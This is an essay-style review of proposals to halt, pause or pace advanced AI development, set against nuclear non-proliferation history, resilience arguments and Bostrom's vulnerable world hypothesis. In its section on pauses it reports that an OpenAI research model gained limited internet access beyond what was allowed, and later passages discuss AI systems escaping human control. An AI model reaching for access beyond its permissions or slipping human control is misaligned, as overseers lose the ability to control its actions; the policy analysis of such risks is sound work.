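People often call all of these proposals "pauses", but they differ in what would end them.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they compare this to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies supported the bill but that it had little chance in a Republican Congress.

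The bill's definition of superintelligence is a problem because it includes AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which some models on sale today arguably do. MIRI's draft uses a narrower definition that covers only AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft relies on computation limits instead.

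A conditional moratorium lasts until a stated condition is met. In 1974, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it. MIRI's draft also sets conditions for ending a moratorium, but they are much harder to meet.

OpenAI has tried something similar on a small scale. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop when something goes wrong, but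 not that it would stay stopped for years while its competitors carried on.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 that the world delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would keep advancing, but gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, says AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

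This is almost the opposite of non-proliferation, because the group wants more countries and companies to share the power that AI brings. It also conflicts with MIRI's plan. If companies published their training methods, anyone with enough chips could use them, and MIRI wants to stop such methods from improving at all. Openness would make cheating easier to notice, but it would also reduce the work needed to cheat.

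A limit on pace lets developers move as fast as they like until they reach a certain level of capability, whenever that happens, and then requires them to show that they have adequate safeguards before going further. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the limits to evolve, and they still think it imperative to build smarter AI. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right unless someone other than the companies decides which safeguards are good enough.

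OpenAI's suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time. Its perplexity is then 8, and a model that predicts better has a lower score. In general,

perplexity = e^L,

where L, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

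Perplexity has one clear advantage over MIRI's limit on computation. A more efficient training method can make a company's models more capable without using more computation, but it will usually still lower their perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar point from an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on loss would encourage them to do more reinforcement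 learning instead. MIRI's draft avoids this last problem by counting reinforcement learning towards its computation limits, so a workable rule might need to measure both loss and computation.

### What a halt would cost

Suleyman argues that nobody will give up the gains from AI and that stagnation is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to objections like these in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book. They write that a ban on building more capable general AI would leave ChatGPT and self-driving cars alone, and they would allow medical AI under supervision. They add that if society wants faster progress, it can build more nuclear power plants or let biochemists do more experiments.

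This is a good answer to the worry about stagnation, because people would probably take years to find all the uses of the models they already had. A halt would still cause large losses. AI researchers would lose much of their field, chip makers would lose customers, and patients might wait longer for treatments that a better model would have helped to find.

The supplement is less convincing on whether governments would agree to stop. It points out that the United States heavily regulates drugs, housing, nuclear power and even hairdressing. Those rules have slowed things down, but each applies in only one country, and a halt to superintelligence would have to work everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Yudkowsky and Soares think leaders would cooperate if they understood the danger,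 because nobody can enjoy the gains from a technology that kills everyone. That may be true, but leaders would first have to accept the most disputed part of the argument.

### Where containment ends

Suleyman is willing to stop particular systems, but his plan is still containment because development continues unless someone decides to stop it. Under a halt, development stays stopped unless someone decides to allow it. The difference matters most when regulators are slow, divided or badly informed, because their inaction lets dangerous systems through under containment and holds back safe ones under a halt.

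MIRI's draft counts as a halt for large training runs, since a run can begin only if both the American and the Chinese inspectors approve it. OpenAI's pauses were containment, because the company trained its models by default and stopped after a problem arose. Altman and Brockman's proposal would amount to a temporary halt at each new limit if outsiders enforced it, but to a weak form of containment if each company judged its own safeguards.

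Licensing can either regulate a technology or halt it. Drug companies need permission before they sell a new medicine, but regulators tell them which trials to run, and many medicines pass. MIRI's draft offers developers no such test for superintelligence, because its supporters think nobody yet knows how to write one.

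## The case for resilience and against the nuclear model

Supporters of resilience expect dangerous AI capabilities to spread, and would rather prepare for attacks than try to stop the spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They think it may bring great change, but only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it, and that people will stay in charge.

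### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use "non-proliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can get powerful AI, including export controls on chips, licences for building models and bans on open-weight models. They think it is too late for such limits. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and governments and rich companies can easily afford the computing power. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more and more places, and a criminal could build a model without applying for a licence.

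A government that kept trying to contain AI would need harsher measures. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that export controls do nothing about models that anyone can download or use over the internet. To keep a capability from terrorists, a government would have to restrict those models too, and would need permanent authority over what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask where supporters would stop, for example whether every new model would need approval or AI researchers would need permission to move abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues have partly answered this, since they would ban publishing the most dangerous weights but would not license developers.

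They also object on principle, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They put forecasts of AI catastrophe in this category because the estimates vary by orders of magnitude and there are no similar past events to check them against. Applied strictly, this principle would rule out most precautions against anything new. In the follow-up, however, they accept precaution if the justification is strong enough.

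Officials can also abuse the power to approve models. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of the company's models. An article in Lawfare (2026) says that some government review will probably be necessary, but that a process with unknown standards may reward companies more for good relations with officials than for safety. It also says that pre-release reviews miss models that companies use only internally.

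Their last objection is that non-proliferation leaves society brittle. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw will expose them all. In the 2000s, worms spread across the world because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Under restriction, only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. And a government that had relied on keeping a model secret would have few other defenses ready when somebody stole the weights or found a cheaper way to train one.

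This is a good argument against relying on non-proliferation alone, but a government can restrict a model and improve its own defences at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan also overstate the nuclear regime's durability when they write that, once built, it did not need rebuilding every few years. It needed major repairs after India's test in 1974 and again after the Gulf War. Still, those repairs came about two decades apart, and controls on AI would need repairs much more often.

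### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor want to put most defences at the target of an attack. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. The criminal might ask an AI model to summarise someone's public profile and then write a persuasive message. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better, and they work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

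The example fits phishing, but not every kind of misuse. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a biological virus spread more easily, and most who have one work in laboratories that could vouch for them. Refusals and managed access make much more sense for these requests than for phishing.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence comes from cybersecurity. Programmers have long used fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the software they were testing. Google has since added language models to its own fuzzing tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition was painful, with 15-year-olds knocking major shopping sites offline, and they expect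 schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. They want governments to help such places test their systems and to pay outsiders who find flaws. Against biological attacks, they would start with better screening of DNA orders.

AI can run some of these defences. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) calls for a "digital immune system" of models that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to anything unusual before a person notices. Bill Joy's objection to Drexler's planetary immune system applies here in a milder form, because a system that acts before a person has checked will sometimes shut out legitimate users.

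Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building the knowledge that other policies need, through research, transparency rules and technical staff in government
- specific defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and the power to regulate it more widely, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one

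They think the first three would help whatever happens with AI. They concede that the fourth could "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence", so they would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. Their forecast of slow adoption in important work already looks wrong for AI research, given how much of it Claude now leads at Anthropic, but that mainly weakens the case for the fourth group. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects their premise but argues that their policy conclusions may still be correct, because defenders need to keep pace as attackers speed up.

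Kapoor and Narayanan blame politics for how little governments have done to build resilience. In the United States, it requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local bodies to act on what they learn. Restricting AI companies takes one order from the president and puts the burden on the firms that created the risk, which many people find satisfying. This explanation weakens their complaint that non-proliferation needs too much coordination, since resilience also needs plenty. The advantage of resilience is that partial efforts still help. If half the country's hospitals improve their security, those hospitals are safer, whereas a ban on a model's weights fails everywhere once one copy gets out.

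### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI is a normal technology. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) replies to Hendrycks and colleagues. She shares their fear of terrorists using AI and agrees that society isn't ready, but she disagrees that the only answer is to deny terrorists the technology indefinitely.

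Her argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. The best model in the world costs more to train every year, so a government can monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with a particular attack, and the cost of building one falls quickly once somebody has built the first.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology never developed like that, but she thinks AI is doing so. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

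She calls the interval between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. A simple model shows how restriction affects its length. Suppose that the first model with a dangerous capability costs *C* to train, a terrorist group can spend *A*, and the cost of matching that model falls by a factor of *f* every year. The group can train its own after

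*t* = ln(*C*/*A*) ÷ ln *f* years.

If the first model costs $100 million, the group has $1 million, and costs fall threefold a year, the buffer lasts about 4.2 years. If chip controls doubled the price the group had to pay, they would extend the buffer by ln 2 ÷ ln 3 years, or a little over seven months. That delay would be useful, but it would not stop the group from eventually affording the model. And if a company publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, the buffer ends that day, however much the model cost to train.

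Toner suggests using the time to teach power and water companies about the attacks they will face, to put the best models into defensive software before attackers have anything similar, and to plan for recovery. She also lists measures against pandemics, such as stockpiling protective equipment. She says these are not the right recommendations, because she isn't an expert in either field, and offers them to show roughly the scale required.

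A government can gain time at either end of the buffer. It can delay wide access, and Toner supports keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. It can also start preparing earlier if it knows what is coming. AI companies now test how much their models help novices with biological weapons, and in early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help with known threats, which Toner took as the signal to start preparing.

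The buffer may still be too short, since open models trail the best ones by only a few months. A software company can fix a known flaw in that time, but a water company can't replace its control systems, and nobody can develop a universal flu vaccine. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly give models that people have already downloaded much better hacking abilities, leaving no buffer. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several such threats arrive within a few years.

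### Critics of the nuclear comparison

There are many objections to treating AI like nuclear technology. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) stress that nuclear materials leave traces that inspectors can measure, while AI is mostly software. They add that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had proved the danger of nuclear weapons, while nobody had hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The point about evidence has weakened since 2023, because developers themselves now report signs of dangerous capabilities, though AI has still not caused anything like Hiroshima.

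Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, emphasise that private companies in many countries develop AI, and that no technical line separates its peaceful uses from harmful ones. The same model might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent. They are right about AI, but they overstate how clear the line is for nuclear technology when they write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since Japan built its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to recycle reactor fuel.

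*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, argues that AI has no input that governments can deny to others as they can fissile material. It adds that a state either has the bomb or doesn't, and that even an old bomb changes how other states treat the country that has it, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. Kahn and Horowitz allow that superintelligence might be an exception. They also point out that having more physics PhDs would make it easier for a country to build weapons, yet nobody regulates doctorates as weapons.

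In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares an American president's power to order a nuclear attack alone with the power of an AI company's chief executive to release a model that may later harm millions of people. She finds the comparison useful because both cases show the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. But the harm from AI comes later, through users, and she quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article on the trouble with the nuclear-AI analogy, which says that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. The closest was Atoms for Peace, under which the United States gave reactors to other countries, but it could count those reactors.

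*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest nuclear power as a better comparison for accidents, because a country that runs its reactors badly mostly harms itself and so has a reason to be careful. Chernobyl is an exception, since its fallout spread across much of Europe.

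The critics propose other models. Afina and Lewis favour the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies test medicines in stages before selling them. AI Frontiers prefers bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero would restrain behaviour where the technology can't be contained. In 2015, for example, the American and Chinese presidents pledged not to steal trade secrets by hacking, though neither country could stop the other from learning to hack. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than any international framework.

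Hatz replies that critics misunderstand what the comparison is for. In the works she reviewed, the comparison often did not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Scholars borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with MAIM. They also look for warnings, as Toby Ord did when he studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI companies shouldn't put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them time at the end. And because governments once seriously discussed giving all dangerous atomic work to an international body, people can propose something similar for AI without sounding absurd.

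Hatz is right that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, since it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. But she included only works that drew on nuclear history to learn something about AI, so it isn't surprising that they found it helpful. Her defence also doesn't answer the main criticism. A government that plans to treat chips like enriched uranium needs chips to actually resemble uranium, even though a historian can learn a lot from the Baruch Plan whether or not they do.

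### Bostrom's urn

Every proposal for resilience assumes that defenders can keep up. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers what would happen if they couldn't. He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than wise policy.

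He imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that world, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. Governments might have closed physics departments, but students would have guessed the reason. After the first few cities burned, the police might have confiscated all the glass. The scenario is an extreme version of Toner's shrinking uranium, and no amount of preparation would make its cities safe.

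Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very varied motives, including a few who would destroy everything even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

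| Type | His example | Why disaster follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Everyone believes the technology is worth using, and they are wrong |
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to |
| 2a | Nuclear weapons that make a first strike safe | Powerful states gain by attacking first |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Many people each gain from doing a little damage, and it adds up |

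Type 1 is the hardest case for supporters of resilience. Bostrom considers a team of five moderately skilled people working for a year. If they produce one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they produce a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one such team has to succeed.

He also explains why halving the number of people who want to cause such a disaster might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It might be one or hundreds of thousands, and halving the number of willing people helps only if the number required falls in a narrow range. The same reasoning applies to defences. If the number required could be anywhere within six orders of magnitude, a defence that stops half of all attacks covers about 5 per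 cent of that range (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 6). One that stops 99 attacks in 100 covers a third (2 ÷ 6), which is a large benefit but leaves two thirds of the range uncovered.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. His argument doesn't favour the nuclear model, because controlling materials fails if the ingredients are everywhere, and he calls censorship a stopgap at best.

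### What surveillance would cost

Bostrom argues that the world would need effective global governance and extremely effective preventive policing to protect itself against most types of vulnerability. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI systems monitor the feeds and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send the police. He estimates that this would cost around $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

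Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, which means at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the system caught all of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 each year, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people a year, or a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might accept locking up innocent people in that proportion after a few great cities had been destroyed, but it would be very hard to justify before then.

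Bostrom lists the political dangers himself. A dictator could use the necklaces to prevent any rebellion. A majority could force its opinions on everyone else, and people who knew they were always being recorded would become duller and more cautious. If a bad ideology captured a world government, nobody would be left outside to show that a better system was possible. This is an extreme form of the dystopia Suleyman fears, and Bostrom does not say whether the protection would be worth it.

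Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball may not work, because building the system would take years and the warning might come only days ahead. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. That seems to provide little protection and still carry much of the danger, since the next government could switch it on for its own reasons.

The Panopticon also wouldn't help much with Type 2a, and might make it worse, because states that control their own people very well have fought the bloodiest wars. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that centralised safety measures can give AI systems the access and authority that would make a misaligned one dangerous. The Panopticon would be an especially clear case, because it would let AI systems see everything that everyone does.

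### Using delay to build defences

Bostrom's more modest proposal, which he calls differential technological development, is close to Toner's. People would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or soon after. For instance, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

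In both versions, delay and resilience depend on each other. A year's delay is wasted if hospitals don't use it to fix their systems, and a good plan to fix them is no use if attackers get the capability first. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise want adaptation to complement limits on AI's spread, not replace them. Even opponents of non-proliferation mostly accept this. Kapoor and Narayanan write that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and AI Frontiers treats export controls as a way to gain time that governments must then use well.

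Toner thinks part of the disagreement is a misunderstanding. When she presses people who call for non-proliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, and to worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control as about terrorists. She thinks they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable, and as a result seem to want permanent surveillance. She adds that her own argument covers only misuse. She is much less confident that a buffer would help if AI systems escaped human control, because people have long experience of adapting to weapons in the wrong hands but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

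Researchers disagree about what to do if the buffer runs out before the defences are ready. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep the restrictions, and their proposed ban on publishing the most dangerous weights has no end date. Toner expects the restrictions to become more intrusive and less effective each year, and would put the effort into defences, even if those defences might fail. Narayanan and Kapoor would go further and cautiously encourage releasing open models now, so that more defenders can use them.

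## Did nuclear controls limit the spread of weapons?

Nuclear weapons have spread far less than governments once feared. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. At the time, only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France did. By the end of the 1970s, there were seven or eight nuclear-armed countries, depending on when one dates South Africa's first bomb. Today there are nine. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the first four, and South Africa has given up its weapons. After India's test in 1974, the CIA judged that ten more countries had the means and the motive to build a bomb, according to the history website Bunk, but only three went on to build one.

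Kennedy's forecast may have been too high, so the smaller number of nuclear states that followed doesn't prove that nuclear controls worked, though people who want to contain AI often treat it as proof. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time, so he had good reason to stress the danger. If most of the countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one, the number would have stayed low without any treaty or inspectors.

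Bleek counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons (*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, 2017), although the summary from the paper's other publisher gives 16 programmes. Almost half of the interested governments stopped before launching a programme, while most that launched one acquired weapons. If controls made a difference, they probably did so early. These counts depend on judgement. Another list, which includes Australia as a serious attempt, has 17 programmes since 1954 alone.

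### Why governments gave up

South Korea began working towards a bomb in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States pressed both governments to cancel the sale and warned that American loans, reactors and military protection were at stake. South Korea gave up the plant in 1976. Taiwan gave in to similar pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988. That year, a senior nuclear scientist who had been spying for the CIA fled to the United States, and the Americans had Taiwan's research reactor shut down.

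Supply controls, threats and alliance guarantees all contributed to these two successes, and their effects are hard to separate. The United States could threaten to withdraw its protection only because it was already protecting both countries. A study by Bleek and Lorber, which Gartzke and Kroenig summarise, supports the idea that such guarantees reduce a state's desire for nuclear weapons. The guarantees did not remove that desire in South Korea or Taiwan, where the governments doubted that the protection would last.

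South Africa is the best example of a government that lost interest. It feared Soviet influence in the region and had no ally to protect it, and by 1989 it had built six bombs. By then, Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and President F. W. de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. He ordered the bombs dismantled. Sanctions may have contributed to that decision, but they had not stopped South Africa from building the bombs.

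Most countries never seriously pursued nuclear weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, lists 28 that built, inherited or started building nuclear power reactors but did not seriously pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009, including Japan and Finland, which both had dangerous neighbours. This is strong evidence that low demand for weapons helped limit their spread. But policy also had some influence on demand, since Japan might have wanted a bomb much more without American protection.

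Libya shows that a government can want a bomb, have the money for one, and still fall far short. It bought centrifuges and a weapon design on the black market, but had very few centrifuges running when it gave up the programme in December 2003. By then it had other reasons to stop, including years of sanctions, the recent invasion of Iraq, and the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A more competent programme might have been finished before any of these mattered.

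Luck was probably decisive in Iraq. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered a decade later. Miller describes a 1983 CIA report that found no identifiable weapons programme and judged that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. The analysts were watching for reactors while Iraq was pursuing enrichment. Miller thinks that by 1991 Iraq was only a few years from a basic weapon, and some experts have estimated less than a year. The programme ended because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which the United States and its allies fought mainly for reasons other than nuclear weapons.

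### How much credit the treaty deserves

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its safeguards. This is true, but a country can still make progress toward a bomb while in the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985 and did not tell inspectors about its reactors until 1992. The IAEA concluded that by then the country had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea did not test a bomb until after it had left the treaty.

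Sceptics reply that governments join because they don't want the bomb anyway. A made-up example with 100 countries and a treaty that changes nobody's behaviour shows how much this could distort the figures. Ten governments want the bomb, of which six stay out of the treaty and four join as cover. Of the 90 that don't want it, 86 join and four stay out. Six of the ten non-members are therefore pursuing a bomb, compared with four of the 90 members. A simple comparison of the two groups would wrongly suggest that the treaty had cut the pursuit of weapons by more than 90 per cent.

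Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in 2016. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given what was known about it, and then matched members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join and were similar in other ways. In the matched sample, a country's estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

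This is better evidence than the earlier studies provided. Six of those found that treaty members were less likely to seek weapons, and seven found mixed results or nothing significant. But matching can only correct for differences that researchers can observe, and governments that want a bomb work hard to hide their intentions. CSIS notes that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result. A smaller difference could still exaggerate the result, so the sixfold gap suggests that the treaty helped but does not reliably show how much.

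The case histories suggest that inspections helped by giving other governments grounds to act. Inspectors revealed a good deal about the nuclear programmes in North Korea and Iran, but this information was useful only when someone was willing to impose a penalty.

### Sanctions and the governments that feared them

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that sanctions worked mainly by deterring governments from starting weapons programmes. From the late 1970s, American law made the threat of sanctions credible, so leaders could work out the penalties in advance, and those who depended heavily on the United States didn't start a programme. The governments that went ahead were isolated and had little to lose, so the sanctions that the United States actually imposed mostly failed. Pakistan and North Korea, for example, built bombs despite them.

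Nicholas Miller tested the argument that sanctions deterred new nuclear programmes but did not stop existing ones. He used data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The statistics support the argument. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since.

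In the same period, the Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting (in 1975) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew from 57 members at the end of 1970 to 191, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021), so the decline alone doesn't prove that sanctions caused it. Miller's better evidence is that the countries most dependent on the United States were also the most likely to go without nuclear weapons. In a set of reviews published by the scholarly forum ISSF, Julia Macdonald found this argument convincing, though she was sceptical of Gavin's much broader claims about American policy.

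If Miller is right, non-proliferation worked largely because one country was rich and powerful enough to punish almost any other, and because governments believed they could avoid punishment by complying. Both conditions can weaken. Another review in the ISSF collection cites President Trump's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as an example of how easily a president can abandon a predecessor's commitments. Miller (2019) later urged Washington to lift sanctions promptly when a government makes a deal, and to stop demanding changes in many other areas first.

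### Did civil nuclear help spread the bomb?

Containment is supposed to let peaceful use continue, but peaceful nuclear assistance may make weapons more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk.

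Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's own research concerns more sensitive help, meaning enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civil assistance.

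Miller's 2017 study challenged the wider belief that nuclear power leads to weapons. It compared the chance that a country would start a weapons programme in any one year between 1954 and 2000, with and without nuclear power. The numbers of programmes in this table follow from Miller's percentages and sample sizes:

| What counts as nuclear power | Countries without it | Countries with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
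| A power reactor in operation | 0.25% a year (14 programmes) | 0.17% a year (1 programme) |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% a year (11 programmes) | 0.51% a year (4 programmes) |

Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a weapons programme easier in any case, so the second comparison supports the old fear less than it seems to. After Miller adjusted for this, countries with nuclear power had about 40 per cent higher odds of starting a programme, a difference that was not statistically significant. Countries with basic industrial capacity had seven times the odds of those without it. None of Miller's nine versions of the analysis showed a clear effect of nuclear power, and in seven of them it was associated with slightly lower odds.

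The key group has only four programmes, so such a study could easily miss a real effect, and Miller admits that its statistical power is limited. Iran is a doubtful member of the group because it had stopped building its reactor when its weapons programme began. Leaving Iran out shrinks the apparent effect by about a quarter, even before adjusting for wealth.

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted many kinds of assistance, including help that never led to a power station. Miller left out research reactors, and the plutonium in India's 1974 device came from one. A country can learn most of what it needs from small research projects and stay fairly independent, but a power industry ties it to foreign suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor,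 and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A government that lost its fuel supply would have to answer to its voters or its military for the resulting power cuts.

Peaceful use therefore seems compatible with control if the user remains dependent on the supplier. The IAEA's own technical assistance may be an exception. Gartzke and Kroenig cite a study by Brown and Kaplow that found this assistance makes proliferation more likely.

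### Centrifuges and the Khan network

In 1945 a country that wanted enriched uranium needed something like the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and produce enough uranium for a bomb each year. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, makes this comparison in a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), and estimates that such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

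Centrifuge technology spread through people as much as through equipment. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, helped develop an efficient centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union and was released in 1956. American intelligence agents found him, and he repeated the work at the University of Virginia. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces to that work the later centrifuges of the United States and of Urenco, a company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands.

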